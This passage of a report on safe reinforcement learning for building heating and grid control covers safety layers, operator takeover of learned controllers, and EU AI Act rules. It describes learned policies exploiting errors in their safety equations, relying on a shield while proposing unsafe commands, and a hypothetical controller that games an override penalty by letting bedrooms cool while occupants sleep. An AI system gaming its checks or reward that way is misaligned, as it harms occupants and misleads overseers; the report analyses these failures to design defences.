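In several simulations, MPC has done better than learned controllers. On the Smart Buildings Challenge's hidden test buildings, where lower scores are better, Chen and colleagues' MPC scored 0.0119, while their PPO controllers scored between 0.0354 and 0.0585. The best PPO score was about three times as high as MPC's. These PPO controllers had trained for only 1.2 million steps, and the Lagrangian version later improved in other tests, but not nearly enough to close a gap that large.

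That MPC was also quite simple. It planned only five minutes ahead and left night-time settings and morning warm-up to fixed rules. Its advantage therefore came from calculating each command with a model of the rooms, not from elaborate planning.

Liebeskind and colleagues' results are closer. At a weight of 2, MPC used about the same energy as the learned controllers and caused half the discomfort. MPC usually balanced energy use and comfort better in the two colder test periods, while SAC usually did in the mildest. But MPC received exact weather forecasts for the next 24 hours and the amount of heat the occupants and appliances would give off. The learned controllers received forecasts for only a few points over the next 12 hours and no information about that heat.

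They also list earlier comparisons, most of which favour MPC. In one study of home demand response, a learned controller achieved on average 62% of MPC's cost savings. In another study, SAC saved 7.1% of energy over a simulated year, while three kinds of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4%. In the Indiana house, the savings were too uncertain to tell which method saved more. Learning did better than MPC in a study of systems that combine several energy sources, where forecasts had realistic errors and MPC used a simplified linear model.

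None of these comparisons tested more than one way of handling comfort for each method, so some of the differences may come from the chosen weight. Comfort figures are also hard to compare across studies. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an MPC system that saved about 12% of energy while affecting comfort by less than 0.5 °C, and a learned controller that cut costs by up to 45% under a looser limit, staying within 1.2 °C of its setpoints.

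A learned controller trained in simulation needs a model of the building, as MPC does. The usual objection to MPC is the effort of modelling each building, which Sanchez and Cai call a major barrier to its wider use. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted MPC's model to two weeks of data, and it predicted the next two weeks to within about 0.25 °C. Their learned controllers needed a much more detailed simulation of the same house. Learning avoids the modelling only if the controller trains on the real building or its records, which brings back the risks of exploration and limited data.

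Once trained, a learned controller needs far less computing power than MPC. In Liebeskind and colleagues' tests, it chose a command in about 22 millionths of a second, while MPC took about four seconds. Both are fast enough for a house that needs a new command every 15 minutes. The difference could matter for a cheap thermostat or for a large building with many machines to switch on and off, where MPC's calculations can become much slower.

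Engineers using MPC still have to choose limits and weights carefully, and decide what the controller should do when no plan can satisfy every limit, such as when the house starts too warm. But they can read the limits in the planning problem and change them without retraining the controller.

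## Can a separate check block unsafe commands?

A safety layer checks each command before the equipment receives it, whereas Lagrangian training limits only the expected total of violations. The layer also keeps the limits outside the learned policy, so engineers can read and change them without retraining, as they can with model predictive control. Safety layers have greatly reduced violations in simulation, but in a trial on real equipment, the controllers still sometimes exceeded the limit the layer was meant to enforce.

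### Ranges and forbidden commands

The simplest safety layer is a fixed range for each command. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, the controller could set heating only between 15 and 23 °C and cooling only between 23 and 30 °C. Because the ranges meet at 23 °C, it could not heat and cool the same zone at once. But the ranges still allowed a heating setpoint of 15 °C on a cold night, so they did not keep rooms within their band of 20 to 26 °C. SAC stayed within both ranges all year, yet rooms often left the band.

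Some safety layers compare each command with the current state of the equipment. *STEMS* (2025), a design for controlling several buildings at once, checks every command against limits on battery charge and building power, partly because an overcharged battery can catch fire. A command that meets all the limits goes straight to the equipment.

*Masking* removes unsafe commands from the policy's list of options. At FLEXLAB, where the controller had only four options, a mask could have removed the two with warmer water as soon as the room neared its upper limit, well before the safety algorithm activated. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, found that researchers had used masking mainly with short lists of actions, in games and simple test problems. If a setpoint can take any value, designers have no such list to mask, but they can check a large sample of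 values, as Luo and colleagues did for their chiller plants, or calculate a correction.

### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

*Projection* replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that satisfies every limit. Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, write the correction as

safe command = the value of a that minimises ½(a − ã)², with cⱼ(s, a) ≤ 0 for every limit j

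Here ã is the command that the policy proposes and s is the current state. Each cⱼ is a formula that is positive when the command would break limit j. If there are several commands, the layer minimises the sum of their squared changes.

Suppose a heat pump warms water for underfloor heating, and a model predicts that the room will be at 12 + 0.2a degrees in an hour, where a is the water setpoint. The room should stay at or above 20 °C, so the limit is

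20 − (12 + 0.2a) ≤ 0

which means that a must be at least 40 °C. If the policy proposes 30 °C, the room would fall to 18 °C, so the layer sends 40 °C instead. A proposal of 45 °C passes unchanged.

The corrected command is predicted to bring the room exactly to its 20 °C minimum, so a model error of half a degree could leave it at 19.5 °C. Designers can allow for this by requiring a predicted temperature of at least 20.5 °C, which raises the corrected setpoint to 42.5 °C and uses a little more energy.

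The nearest safe command may also perform poorly. Ceusters and colleagues simulated a local energy system with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and stores for heat and electricity. The main constraint was that heat production had to match demand. On a scale where a trained controller with no safety layer scores 100, random commands corrected by projection to the nearest safe command scored 86.1, while a simple hand-written rule scored 97.2. Ceusters and colleagues therefore switched to the rule whenever the correction was large, which raised the untrained score from 86.1 to 92.4. The table shows the results after ten simulated years of training. Mismatch is the average gap between heat produced and heat demanded, as a share of the range of demand.

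| Safety layer | Score | Heat mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.1% |
| Hand-written rule replaces every unsafe command | 102.8 | 3.9% |
| Projection | 103.4 | 2.3% |
| Projection, with the rule for large corrections | 103.2 | 2.4% |
| The same, with limit formulas improved from data | 104.9 | 2.5% |

In the *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* benchmark, replacing unsafe commands outright worked better than projection or masking. Ceusters and colleagues found the reverse, but by only 0.6 points. Their replacement method could not handle a requirement that two quantities be equal, so they had to loosen the heat limit for it, which explains its larger mismatch.

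### Simulating each command on a power grid

Switching one line can change the current in many others, so a grid shield may need to simulate each command before sending it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a shield in Grid2Op. It is deterministic, so the same command in the same state always gets the same result. The shield simulates each command one step ahead. If the command would overload a line, the shield blocks it and the controller does nothing for that step.

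Malik combined the shield with two learned policies. One was an ordinary PPO policy that chose each action directly. The other had a learned upper level that chose broad goals for the grid's connections and a lower level that carried them out. Both trained on a grid of 14 substations. Each test run lasted up to 200 five-minute steps, or just under 17 hours. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the average peak line loading, where 1 is the limit.

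| Controller | Normal conditions | After a forced line outage | Large unfamiliar grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 164 steps, 0.92 | 50 steps, 1.21 | 200 steps, 0.88 |
| PPO with shield | 188 steps, 0.89 | 158 steps, 1.14 | not reported |
| Random actions with shield | 102 steps, 0.96 | not reported | not reported |
| Two-level policy | not reported | not reported | 200 steps, 0.98 |
| Two-level policy with shield | not reported | 200 steps, 0.85 | 200 steps, 0.87 |

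After an outage, the shield tripled PPO's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the shield's threshold, which Malik gives as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. Blocking a command does not relieve a line that is already overloaded, and doing nothing can then be unsafe. With the two-level policy, peak loading after outages averaged 0.85, so better commands apparently existed.

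The shield intervened 23.6 times per run with PPO and only 0.25 times with the two-level policy, so most of the two-level policy's advantage probably came from the policy itself. Confirming this would require testing the policy after outages without the shield. Random actions kept the grid running for only 102 steps in normal conditions, even with the shield, so blocking the worst commands was not enough.

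Malik also tested the controllers on unfamiliar grids without retraining them. On one, the shielded two-level policy survived 190 steps on average, with a peak loading of 0.84. On a larger competition grid, every controller, including unshielded PPO, survived all 200 steps, so this test does not show that shielding improves survival on new networks. The shield lowered the two-level policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but unshielded PPO's peak was almost as low, at 0.88. The size of this grid is unclear, because Malik reports 118 buses but only 59 lines, too few to connect them all.

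### Keeping a safe way back

A command can pass a one-step simulation and still break a limit later. In the house that takes three hours to warm up, leaving the heating off at 5:00 breaks no limit in the next few minutes, but the rooms will be too cold at 7:00.

A *predictive filter* plans further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that approves a command only if it can be the first step of a plan that stays within every limit and ends in a known safe region. In that region, a simple backup controller must be able to keep the system within its limits indefinitely. For the house, the region could be rooms that are already warm and that a thermostat can keep warm. If the filter plans at least three hours ahead, it will turn the heating on by 4:00.

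When the proposed command fails this test, the filter uses the plan whose first command is closest to the proposed one. If it can't find a new plan at a later step, it continues with the last plan it found, which still leads to the safe region, and hands over to the backup controller when that plan ends.

This works perfectly only if the model is exact. For uncertain models, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on the predicted states to allow for errors, and they guarantee safety only with a chosen probability. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, which moves much faster than a building's temperature changes.

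*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can still be kept safe. Calculating that set exactly is rarely practical for a building with many rooms and machines.

Predictive filters also need a model of the building, and part of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it can work without one. But the model only has to predict whether the limits will hold, and Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that keeping a system safe is generally easier than running it well. Correcting many commands at once can be slow. *FAITH* (2026) avoids a slow calculation at every step by training a neural network to make the correction directly, but its guarantee holds only as far as the network has learned the limits correctly.

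### How much energy does the protection cost?

How much extra energy the correction uses depends on what the limit protects. In the underfloor heating example, the correction keeps the room two degrees warmer, which would take about 0.13 kWh more electricity an hour in the simplified house from earlier.

A limit on energy use has the opposite effect. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated a heating controller using data from a Swiss research apartment. During a demand response event, the building had a fixed energy budget. The safety filter worked out the average power it could still use:

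average power = energy left in the budget ÷ time left in the event

With 6 kWh and three hours left, the average is 2 kW. The filter then allowed some deviation from this average, depending on the room temperature and the electricity price.

Jüni and colleagues' filter kept the building within its budget in every event. The controller used less energy with the filter than without it, and up to 50% less than a rule-based controller. However, comfort violations rose slightly, because the filter enforced the budget, which protects the grid operator, but not the occupants' comfort band.

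Ceusters and colleagues' scores also improved with a safety layer, but the scores combine energy cost with the heat mismatch, so the energy cost alone may have risen or fallen. The clearest sign of a drawback comes from Chen and colleagues' PPO controller. Correcting its commands made it use more energy, which eventually made its total score 21% worse than with an ordinary penalty.

### When does the guarantee hold?

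A proof that a safety layer respects a limit applies to the layer's equations. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, tested how well it carries over to real equipment. They built four copies of a home's electrical system, each with solar panels, a battery, and heaters that imitated the demand from a household and a car charger. A learned controller, a rule-based controller, model predictive control (MPC) and a decision tree swapped systems every day for 48 days. All four used Ceusters and colleagues' projection layer, which corrected their commands every five seconds to keep each system within its grid connection limit.

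The learned controller still exceeded the limit by a total of 594 Wh, about 0.06% of the electricity it imported. The rule-based controller exceeded it by 408 Wh, MPC by 296 Wh, and the decision tree, which tended to charge the car more slowly, by 27 Wh. These amounts are small, but under the layer's equations they should all have been zero.

Nearly empty batteries caused many of the breaches because they delivered less power than the equations assumed. If one battery stopped discharging while below 10% charge, it would not discharge again until it had recharged past that level. The researchers found no mention of this in the manufacturer's documents. Measurements also came from different systems at slightly different times, which produced large but brief errors when a cloud suddenly cut the solar output. The layer's own software also crashed occasionally. It worked 99.97% of the time, which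 at one check every five seconds means a failed check every four or five hours.

The equations also left out reactive power. They limited only active power, which does useful work, but a circuit breaker responds to the total current, which depends on both. As a result, the main breaker in one house tripped. Ruddick and colleagues added reactive power to the equations halfway through the trial and found that the breaker could carry only about 8.7 kW of active power, not the 9.2 kW that the layer had allowed.

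The rule-based controller needed more corrections than any other, so a conventional fallback controller is not automatically safe. The learned controller's electricity cost 25.5% more than the others'. The protective layer does not explain this difference, because all four controllers had the same one and the learned controller was still exploring.

Learning can make errors in the safety layer's equations more harmful. Ceusters and colleagues found that their policies pushed the energy system to the edge of its limits and exploited the errors that remained. This exploits the equations rather than the reward. If the equations overstate how warm a room will be at low water temperatures, a policy that saves energy will tend to choose those temperatures.

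It is hard to tell how much this exploitation mattered. When Ceusters and colleagues used operating data to improve their equations, the error fell from 3.6% to 1.1% for the heat pump and from 4.2% to 2.2% for the heat store. The heat mismatch did not fall, which is consistent with the policy moving closer to the new limits. But most of the remaining mismatch probably came from the simulation's lack of low-level control loops, which better equations would not fix.

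A safety layer also depends on its sensors, as Luo and colleagues' chiller controller did. A second, independent sensor can reveal a fault that more frequent checks of the same faulty reading cannot.

A separate check enforces only the limits on its list. The list for Luo and colleagues' chiller plants had 83. Comparing the check with a detailed simulator may not reveal a missing limit if the same engineers left it out of both.

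### When no command is safe

Suppose a cold spell changes the prediction for the room with underfloor heating to 8 + 0.2a. Keeping the room at 20 °C now takes water at 60 °C, but water above 45 °C will damage the floor. No setpoint satisfies both limits, so the projection formula has no solution. The designers need to decide in advance what the layer should do in this case.

Designers can rank the limits. If protecting the floor comes first, the layer sends a command of 45 °C and the room reaches 17 °C, the warmest the floor limit allows. The network in *FAITH* also produces a command when none passes its test. It is trained to keep both the violation and the correction small, with far more weight on the violation.

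Another option is to switch to a fallback controller, as Luo and colleagues' plants did when their limits contradicted each other. This helps if the layer's limits are too strict or its equations are wrong, but not if the equipment can't do what is required, because no controller can heat that room to 20 °C with water at 45 °C. The only remedy would have been to warm the house before the cold arrived. A predictive filter could do that if it had a good forecast and planned far enough ahead.

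Wabersich and Zeilinger's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the system starts in a state from which a safe plan exists. A house that is already too cold when the controller takes over does not meet that condition. Even if a house does meet it at the start, a broken heat pump could leave it without a safe plan at any time.

### Can a policy come to depend on its shield?

In the original underfloor heating example, the layer changes proposals of 10, 30 and 39 °C to the same 40 °C. All three earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer 39 °C to 10 °C. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A policy can keep proposing unsafe commands throughout training while the building appears to run well.

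The usual remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the layer makes a correction, often by

w × (proposed command − corrected command)²

With w = 0.01, the controller loses 1 point for proposing 30 °C and 9 points for proposing 10 °C. Markgraf and colleagues tested this deduction on several tasks, including an energy task that traded off indoor temperature against electricity cost. For one of their two learning algorithms, the deduction improved results slightly on the energy task and much more on two balancing tasks. On one of the balancing tasks, however, a large weight could make results much worse. Designers therefore still have to choose a weight, but a poor choice is less dangerous here because the layer still blocks unsafe commands.

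*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a controller for a simulated microgrid that had to keep enough charge in two batteries to survive being cut off from the main grid. With the full safety layer, violations were practically zero. When the same policy ran without the safeguard for such a cut-off, the largest violation was 0.40, measured by the batteries' combined charge. A controller trained without the layer reached 0.67. Training with the layer had made the policy somewhat safer, but it still needed the safeguard to avoid violations.

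Developers can check whether a policy depends on the safety layer by running it in a simulator with the layer switched off. They can also count the layer's corrections during normal operation, since Malik treats frequent corrections as a sign that the policy fits its limits poorly. A low count is less informative. In Ruddick and colleagues' trial, the layer made no correction during some of the overloads because its equations did not show them.

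## How do operators and occupants take back control?

When a safety layer misses a problem, somebody has to notice and switch the learned controller off. That person needs enough warning, the authority to act, and a conventional controller ready to take over. In the best-known example, operators at Google's data centres first approved the software's recommendations and later let it run the cooling.

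### From advice to control at Google

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first stage. Neural networks trained on past sensor records predicted the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the software could check its recommendations against the operating limits.

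The team tested the recommendations at a live site by turning them on and off. Cooling energy fell by 40%, which cut the site's overhead (the energy that does not reach the computers) by 15%. Evans and Gao call the saving consistent, but their published graph covers a single day. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites the 40% figure, and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

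The operators learned some useful habits from the software, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but they also said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). A program that recommends new settings every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day, and anyone who approves that many will probably stop checking them properly.

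One way to keep a person in charge is to update setpoints rarely enough that an operator can review them. QCoefficient, an American company that controls large buildings with model predictive control (MPC), usually calculates temperature setpoints once a day, and in some buildings an operator reviews them before they take effect. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) reports that this helped win operators' trust. The drawback is that a plan made in the morning can't respond to an unexpectedly hot afternoon.

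Google chose direct control instead. By August 2018, the software was reading thousands of sensors every five minutes and sending its chosen settings from the cloud to several data centres. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Discard actions that the software is not confident about |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the data centre |
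| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if the software breaks a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant when the software is not in control |
| Human override | Takes priority over any action by the software |

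In the two-layer check, the cloud software compares commands with a list of limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system then compares them with its own limits. The second check can catch a faulty command even if the cloud software has a bug or an outdated list.

Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They measured energy used per unit of cooling, so the software could not improve the figure by cooling less. They attribute the rise to additional data, but the weather may also have helped, since one operator praised the way the software used winter conditions to make colder water. They measured savings against past performance, and the post does not explain how they allowed for the seasons.

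The 30% and the earlier 40% are not directly comparable because they are based on different measures and baselines. Google had also kept the software within a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

Some of the software's best suggestions looked wrong at first. In *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Jim Gao of DeepMind told Trellis that the software had suggested reducing a flow of cooling water where conventional thinking would increase it. Operators who override every surprising command would lose such savings, so they need to tell useful commands from faulty ones. Google's managers could see the software's confidence in a proposed change, which helps only if that confidence is justified. Neither of the company's two posts reports how often operators took over or how often they were right to do so.

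Google appears to have kept the system. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the data centres and that Google had begun offering cloud customers a similar service. Equinix, another data-centre company, now uses reinforcement learning to make small airflow changes within set limits, as Benitez (2026) describes in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*.

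### Was Google's system reinforcement learning?

ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* called the 2018 system reinforcement learning and compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that it was more than predictive control. The posts from 2016 and 2018 describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and software that picks the best action, which would fit either reinforcement learning or predictive control.

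The best evidence comes from the 2022 paper on the chiller trials. Luo and colleagues call their own method reinforcement learning and say its core algorithm is "similar" to the one in Google's data centres, but that doesn't establish whether the older system also explored. The chiller controller explored 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day. Gamble and Gao say only that Google's system discarded low-confidence actions.

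If a controller experiments, some of its odd commands are part of the experiment, and operators need to know which ones.

Luo and colleagues also point out that cooling demand in a Google data centre is fairly stable, while demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside. Their controller had to manage more machines and stay within more limits. Google's good record is therefore weaker evidence for an office or a shopping centre.

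### What a sound handover involves

In the chiller trials, the conventional rules ran the plant by default. The learned controller could send commands, but the plant ignored them until an operator of the building management system turned on a switch. DeepMind and Trane could each stop the learned controller, but only Trane could turn it back on.

It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting. An unnecessary stop wastes some energy, but an automatic restart could bring back a fault before anyone has found it. Engineers found some of the sensor faults in these trials only because the plant had rejected the learned controller and they looked for the reason.

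The fallback controller should start when commands stop arriving, as well as when a limit is broken. If a controller runs in the cloud and the connection fails, the plant could keep following its last command for hours. A simple timer prevents this by starting the fallback after, say, ten minutes without a new command. Henze and colleagues report that engineers in an MPC trial at an office building in Berkeley, California, used alarms and automatic checks for network failures, interrupted services and fouled sensors.

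The fallback controller also has to cope with the state in which the learned controller leaves the plant. If the learned controller stopped one of Luo and colleagues' chillers ten minutes before a handover, the two-hour limit on switching could prevent the conventional rules from restarting it for another hour and 50 minutes, unless the designers allowed an exception for emergencies.

The same problem arises if the owner of the house that takes three hours to warm up switches to the ordinary thermostat at 6:00 while the rooms are still cold. A predictive filter that plans far enough ahead would prevent this.

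The speed of the handover from a learned controller to conventional rules should depend on the reason for it. Suppose the learned controller is holding chilled water at 9 °C and the conventional rules call for 7 °C. Changing the setpoint immediately could start several machines at once. Lowering it by half a degree every five minutes is gentler but takes 20 minutes, which may be too long if the handover happened because the building was overheating.

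### Warning a control room in time

Grid operators have much less time than building managers. In Grid2Op, a line disconnects after 15 minutes above its limit. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to understand a warning and five more to check a remedy and call a power station. The station then needs 12 minutes to cut its output by 60 MW, at 5 MW a minute. The whole response takes 20 minutes, so a warning that arrives when the overload begins is at least five minutes too late.

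Earlier warnings are less certain, so more of them will be false. Suppose a program checks the grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and two of those checks come before a real overload. If the program catches both but also gives a false alarm in 3% of the other checks, the operator receives about nine false alarms a day and two real ones. After a few weeks, the operator may well start to dismiss them all.

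The 2021 round of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition let controllers warn a simulated operator in advance when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each warning used part of a limited attention budget, so entrants had to make their controllers selective about when to give one. The round tested when the controllers gave warnings, but not whether real operators would have understood them or acted in time.

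Operators also need to know when the warning system has stopped. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its control room operators did not realise for more than an hour. Power lines failed in the meantime, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout from spreading. No learned controller was involved, but an operator who relies on one could also mistake a lack of alarms for normal operation.

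### Thermostats that customers cannot change

Occupants usually take back control by changing the thermostat. During a demand response event, this restores their comfort, but demand then falls by less than the grid operator was promised.

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy declared an energy emergency and locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours in hot weather. The customers had joined a voluntary programme that let the utility adjust their thermostats in return for bill credits, and until then they had been able to override the adjustments. Xcel made this decision under the programme's rules, so it was not a shortcut found by a learned controller. The utility treated the lockout as an accepted trade-off, though customers who had not expected it could reasonably disagree.

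Penalties for failing to deliver a promised cut in demand make lockouts more tempting. Suppose a company can reduce demand by 1 kW in each of 1,000 homes and has promised the grid operator 900 kW. If a fifth of the households override the event, the company delivers only 800 kW and may have to pay a fine. Locking the thermostats would prevent the shortfall, but occupants could no longer override the event. The company could instead enrol 1,125 homes, which would deliver 900 kW even if a fifth of them overrode it.

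The override rate also depends on how long the event lasts. More people are likely to override in the fourth hour than in the first, because the rooms are warmer by then, so a rate measured in short events would be too low for a long one. A lockout is most dangerous on the hottest days, when an older or ill person may need cooling urgently. If a programme allows lockouts, it needs an exception that such a person can use immediately, without waiting for a call centre.

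### What a controller learns from overrides

An override shows that somebody disliked the temperature at that moment, but not which temperature they would prefer. Someone who is cold may turn the thermostat up to 25 °C to warm the room faster, even though they would be happy at 21 °C. A controller that treats 25 °C as their preferred temperature will overheat the room the next day.

Overrides can also correct a limit that the occupants chose badly, such as the 18 °C setting in the Indiana house. A controller that learned from the complaints in that house could raise its limit for the time of day when they occurred.

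Adding a penalty for each override to the reward is riskier. In the simplified house from earlier, keeping the rooms 3 degrees cooler for eight hours saves 1.6 kWh. Suppose each override lowers the reward by as much as using 2 kWh. If the occupants are awake and 90% likely to override, the expected penalty is 1.8 kWh, so the controller keeps the house warm. If they are asleep and only 20% likely to override, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 kWh, and the controller maximizes its reward by letting the bedrooms get cold.

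That would be a true exploit of the reward, because the controller would be avoiding overrides rather than discomfort. It could also avoid overrides by cooling the house too slowly for anyone to notice. A fixed minimum temperature blocks both shortcuts, and overrides can then raise or lower the setpoint above that minimum.

### Harms that nobody notices

People override a controller when they can feel or see a problem, but they cannot smell carbon dioxide or tell when a hot-water tank has become cool enough for *Legionella* to grow.

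Equipment wear is just as easy to miss. A compressor rated for 150,000 starts lasts about 17 years at one start an hour and just over four years at four starts an hour. Neither rate would look alarming on any given day. A counter that switches to the fallback controller after too many starts in a week would catch the problem years before a person did.

Even when the harm is visible, an override may come too late to help much. FLEXLAB's automatic safety algorithm took an hour to intervene, and a person who checks the building twice a day could take much longer.

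### Keeping the fallback in practice

Operators who rarely run a plant by hand may forget how, and the conventional rules can go out of date as engineers replace equipment. Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a podcast interview with one of the company's senior engineers, gives an example from backup power. Staff had calculated how often their diesel generators would need a new truckload of fuel. When they rehearsed an emergency delivery, they found that their plan had left out the time needed to get a truck through security, connect the hoses and pump out the fuel. Pumping alone took at least 24 minutes, because a truck carried 7,200 gallons and could unload at most 300 gallons a minute.

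For similar reasons, Google sometimes shuts equipment off instead of only simulating a failure. Owners of learned controllers can do the same by handing the plant to the fallback controller on a schedule, including on hot days. Luo and colleagues' trials did this incidentally by alternating the controllers, so each plant went through about 90 handovers and the conventional rules were never out of use for long.

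### When staff switch it off for good

Some operators take back control permanently. Henze and colleagues drew on a 2023 workshop of researchers and companies working on advanced building control, mostly model predictive control. They report that a few occupant complaints or one frustrated operator can end a project, however much energy it saves. Many operators had also heard earlier vendors promise to "optimise" their buildings and fail. These reports are based on practitioners' experience and do not show how many systems end this way.

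Switching a controller off permanently can be the right decision, particularly if nobody can explain what it is doing, but it can also happen by accident. If a night-shift worker turns the controller off to deal with one cold room, and it can only be restarted manually, it may stay off for months because no one remembers why it was turned off. Recording the reason for each stop and reviewing it the next working day would prevent this without letting the software restart itself.

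Operators are less likely to abandon a system if they can take back control of part of a building. An office manager with one cold meeting room should be able to set that room's temperature and leave the rest of the building under the learned controller. In QCoefficient's experience, starting with a few problem floors can win operators' trust, because they see complaints fall before they hand over more of the building.

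Engineers can also replace a controller with simple rules that copy its strategy. In the Berkeley office, MPC cut the energy use of the rooftop heating and cooling units by about 40% over 31 days of mostly mild weather. The building's engineers then wrote rules that imitated it by adjusting the supply air temperature to the weather outside. These rules achieved much of the saving, and the staff could read and change them.

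## What do regulators require before a controller may act alone?

Regulators mostly set limits, such as the highest voltage a customer may receive or the minimum fresh air an office needs. They hold the grid operator or building owner responsible for meeting those limits, whether a person, a rule or a neural network gives the commands. They seldom approve a learned policy itself. The European Union has also set requirements for the software, but they start in December 2027 and probably exclude most building controllers.

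### When does the EU treat a grid controller as high-risk?

The AI Act, a binding EU law from 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these systems, including AI intended as a *safety component* in the supply of electricity or heating.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that companies use solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or better performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

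That last exception matters because most learned controllers are optimisers. Pan and colleagues trained their generator scheduler only to cut costs, and it overloaded lines in more than a third of the half-hour steps. A vendor could truthfully call such a program cost optimisation, but its mistakes on a real grid could cause a blackout.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define safety components more narrowly. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so a system that only improves cost or efficiency does not qualify. The draft also says companies should consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, had asked for a narrow definition that excluded "supportive or peripheral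 algorithms".

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission drafted them in May, before the July definition. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. The table gives some of the draft's examples, which also appear on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page.

| What the AI system does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
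| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control room of likely outages | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand or imbalances | No |
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals | No |

The first two examples are hard to tell apart. None of the electricity examples covers a controller that switches lines or sets power station output by itself, so the traffic light example is the closest comparison. By that comparison, a controller that relieves overloaded lines without human approval would be high-risk, while a tool that only suggests the switching might not be. However, a vendor can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a person approve each command, because the draft bases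 the classification on the system's purpose.

Splitting the software into parts may not help either, because under the draft, linked AI systems are assessed as a whole when they serve a high-risk purpose together. A cost optimiser safeguarded by ordinary protection relays, which are not AI, has a better case for exclusion than one whose only safeguard is another neural network.

The draft also limits the category to companies that their governments have designated as critical under a separate EU directive. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to do so. Eligible electricity companies include grid operators, generators, and providers of storage or demand response. A large *aggregator*, which combines the flexible demand of many customers, could therefore have high-risk duties while a smaller competitor used the same software without them.

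A designation can be confidential, so a software vendor may not know whether a customer has one. The Commission responds that the customer can demand compliance in the purchase contract without explaining why.

### Does an office controller fall outside?

The draft guidelines define the supply of heating as district heating or cooling, in which one operator serves many buildings. A controller that sets the water temperature for a single office does not supply heating in this sense, and a government is unlikely to designate the office's owner as critical.

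Some of the systems in earlier trials come closer to counting as high-risk. The university plant that Luo and colleagues controlled cooled several campus buildings, which resembles district cooling. The controller of a similar plant in the EU would be high-risk only if the plant had a designated operator and the controller had a safety role. Data-centre services are also on the list of critical infrastructure. For these, the draft counts an AI system that controls fire alarms as high-risk but excludes systems that only improve service quality and operations.

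An office controller could also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product, such as a gas appliance, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. A learned program that replaced a boiler's flame detector would probably qualify, but a learned policy that chooses the boiler's water temperature normally would not.

Under the July regulation, machinery, which includes many large chillers, no longer follows this route. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

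The clause about dangerous failures does not by itself make other building controllers high-risk. A controller whose failure could endanger health by leaving a nursing home dangerously cold could meet the definition of a safety component. But it would be high-risk only if it also belonged to one of the listed kinds of infrastructure or regulated products.

### What does a high-risk controller need?

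The Act divides responsibilities between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the full amended text.

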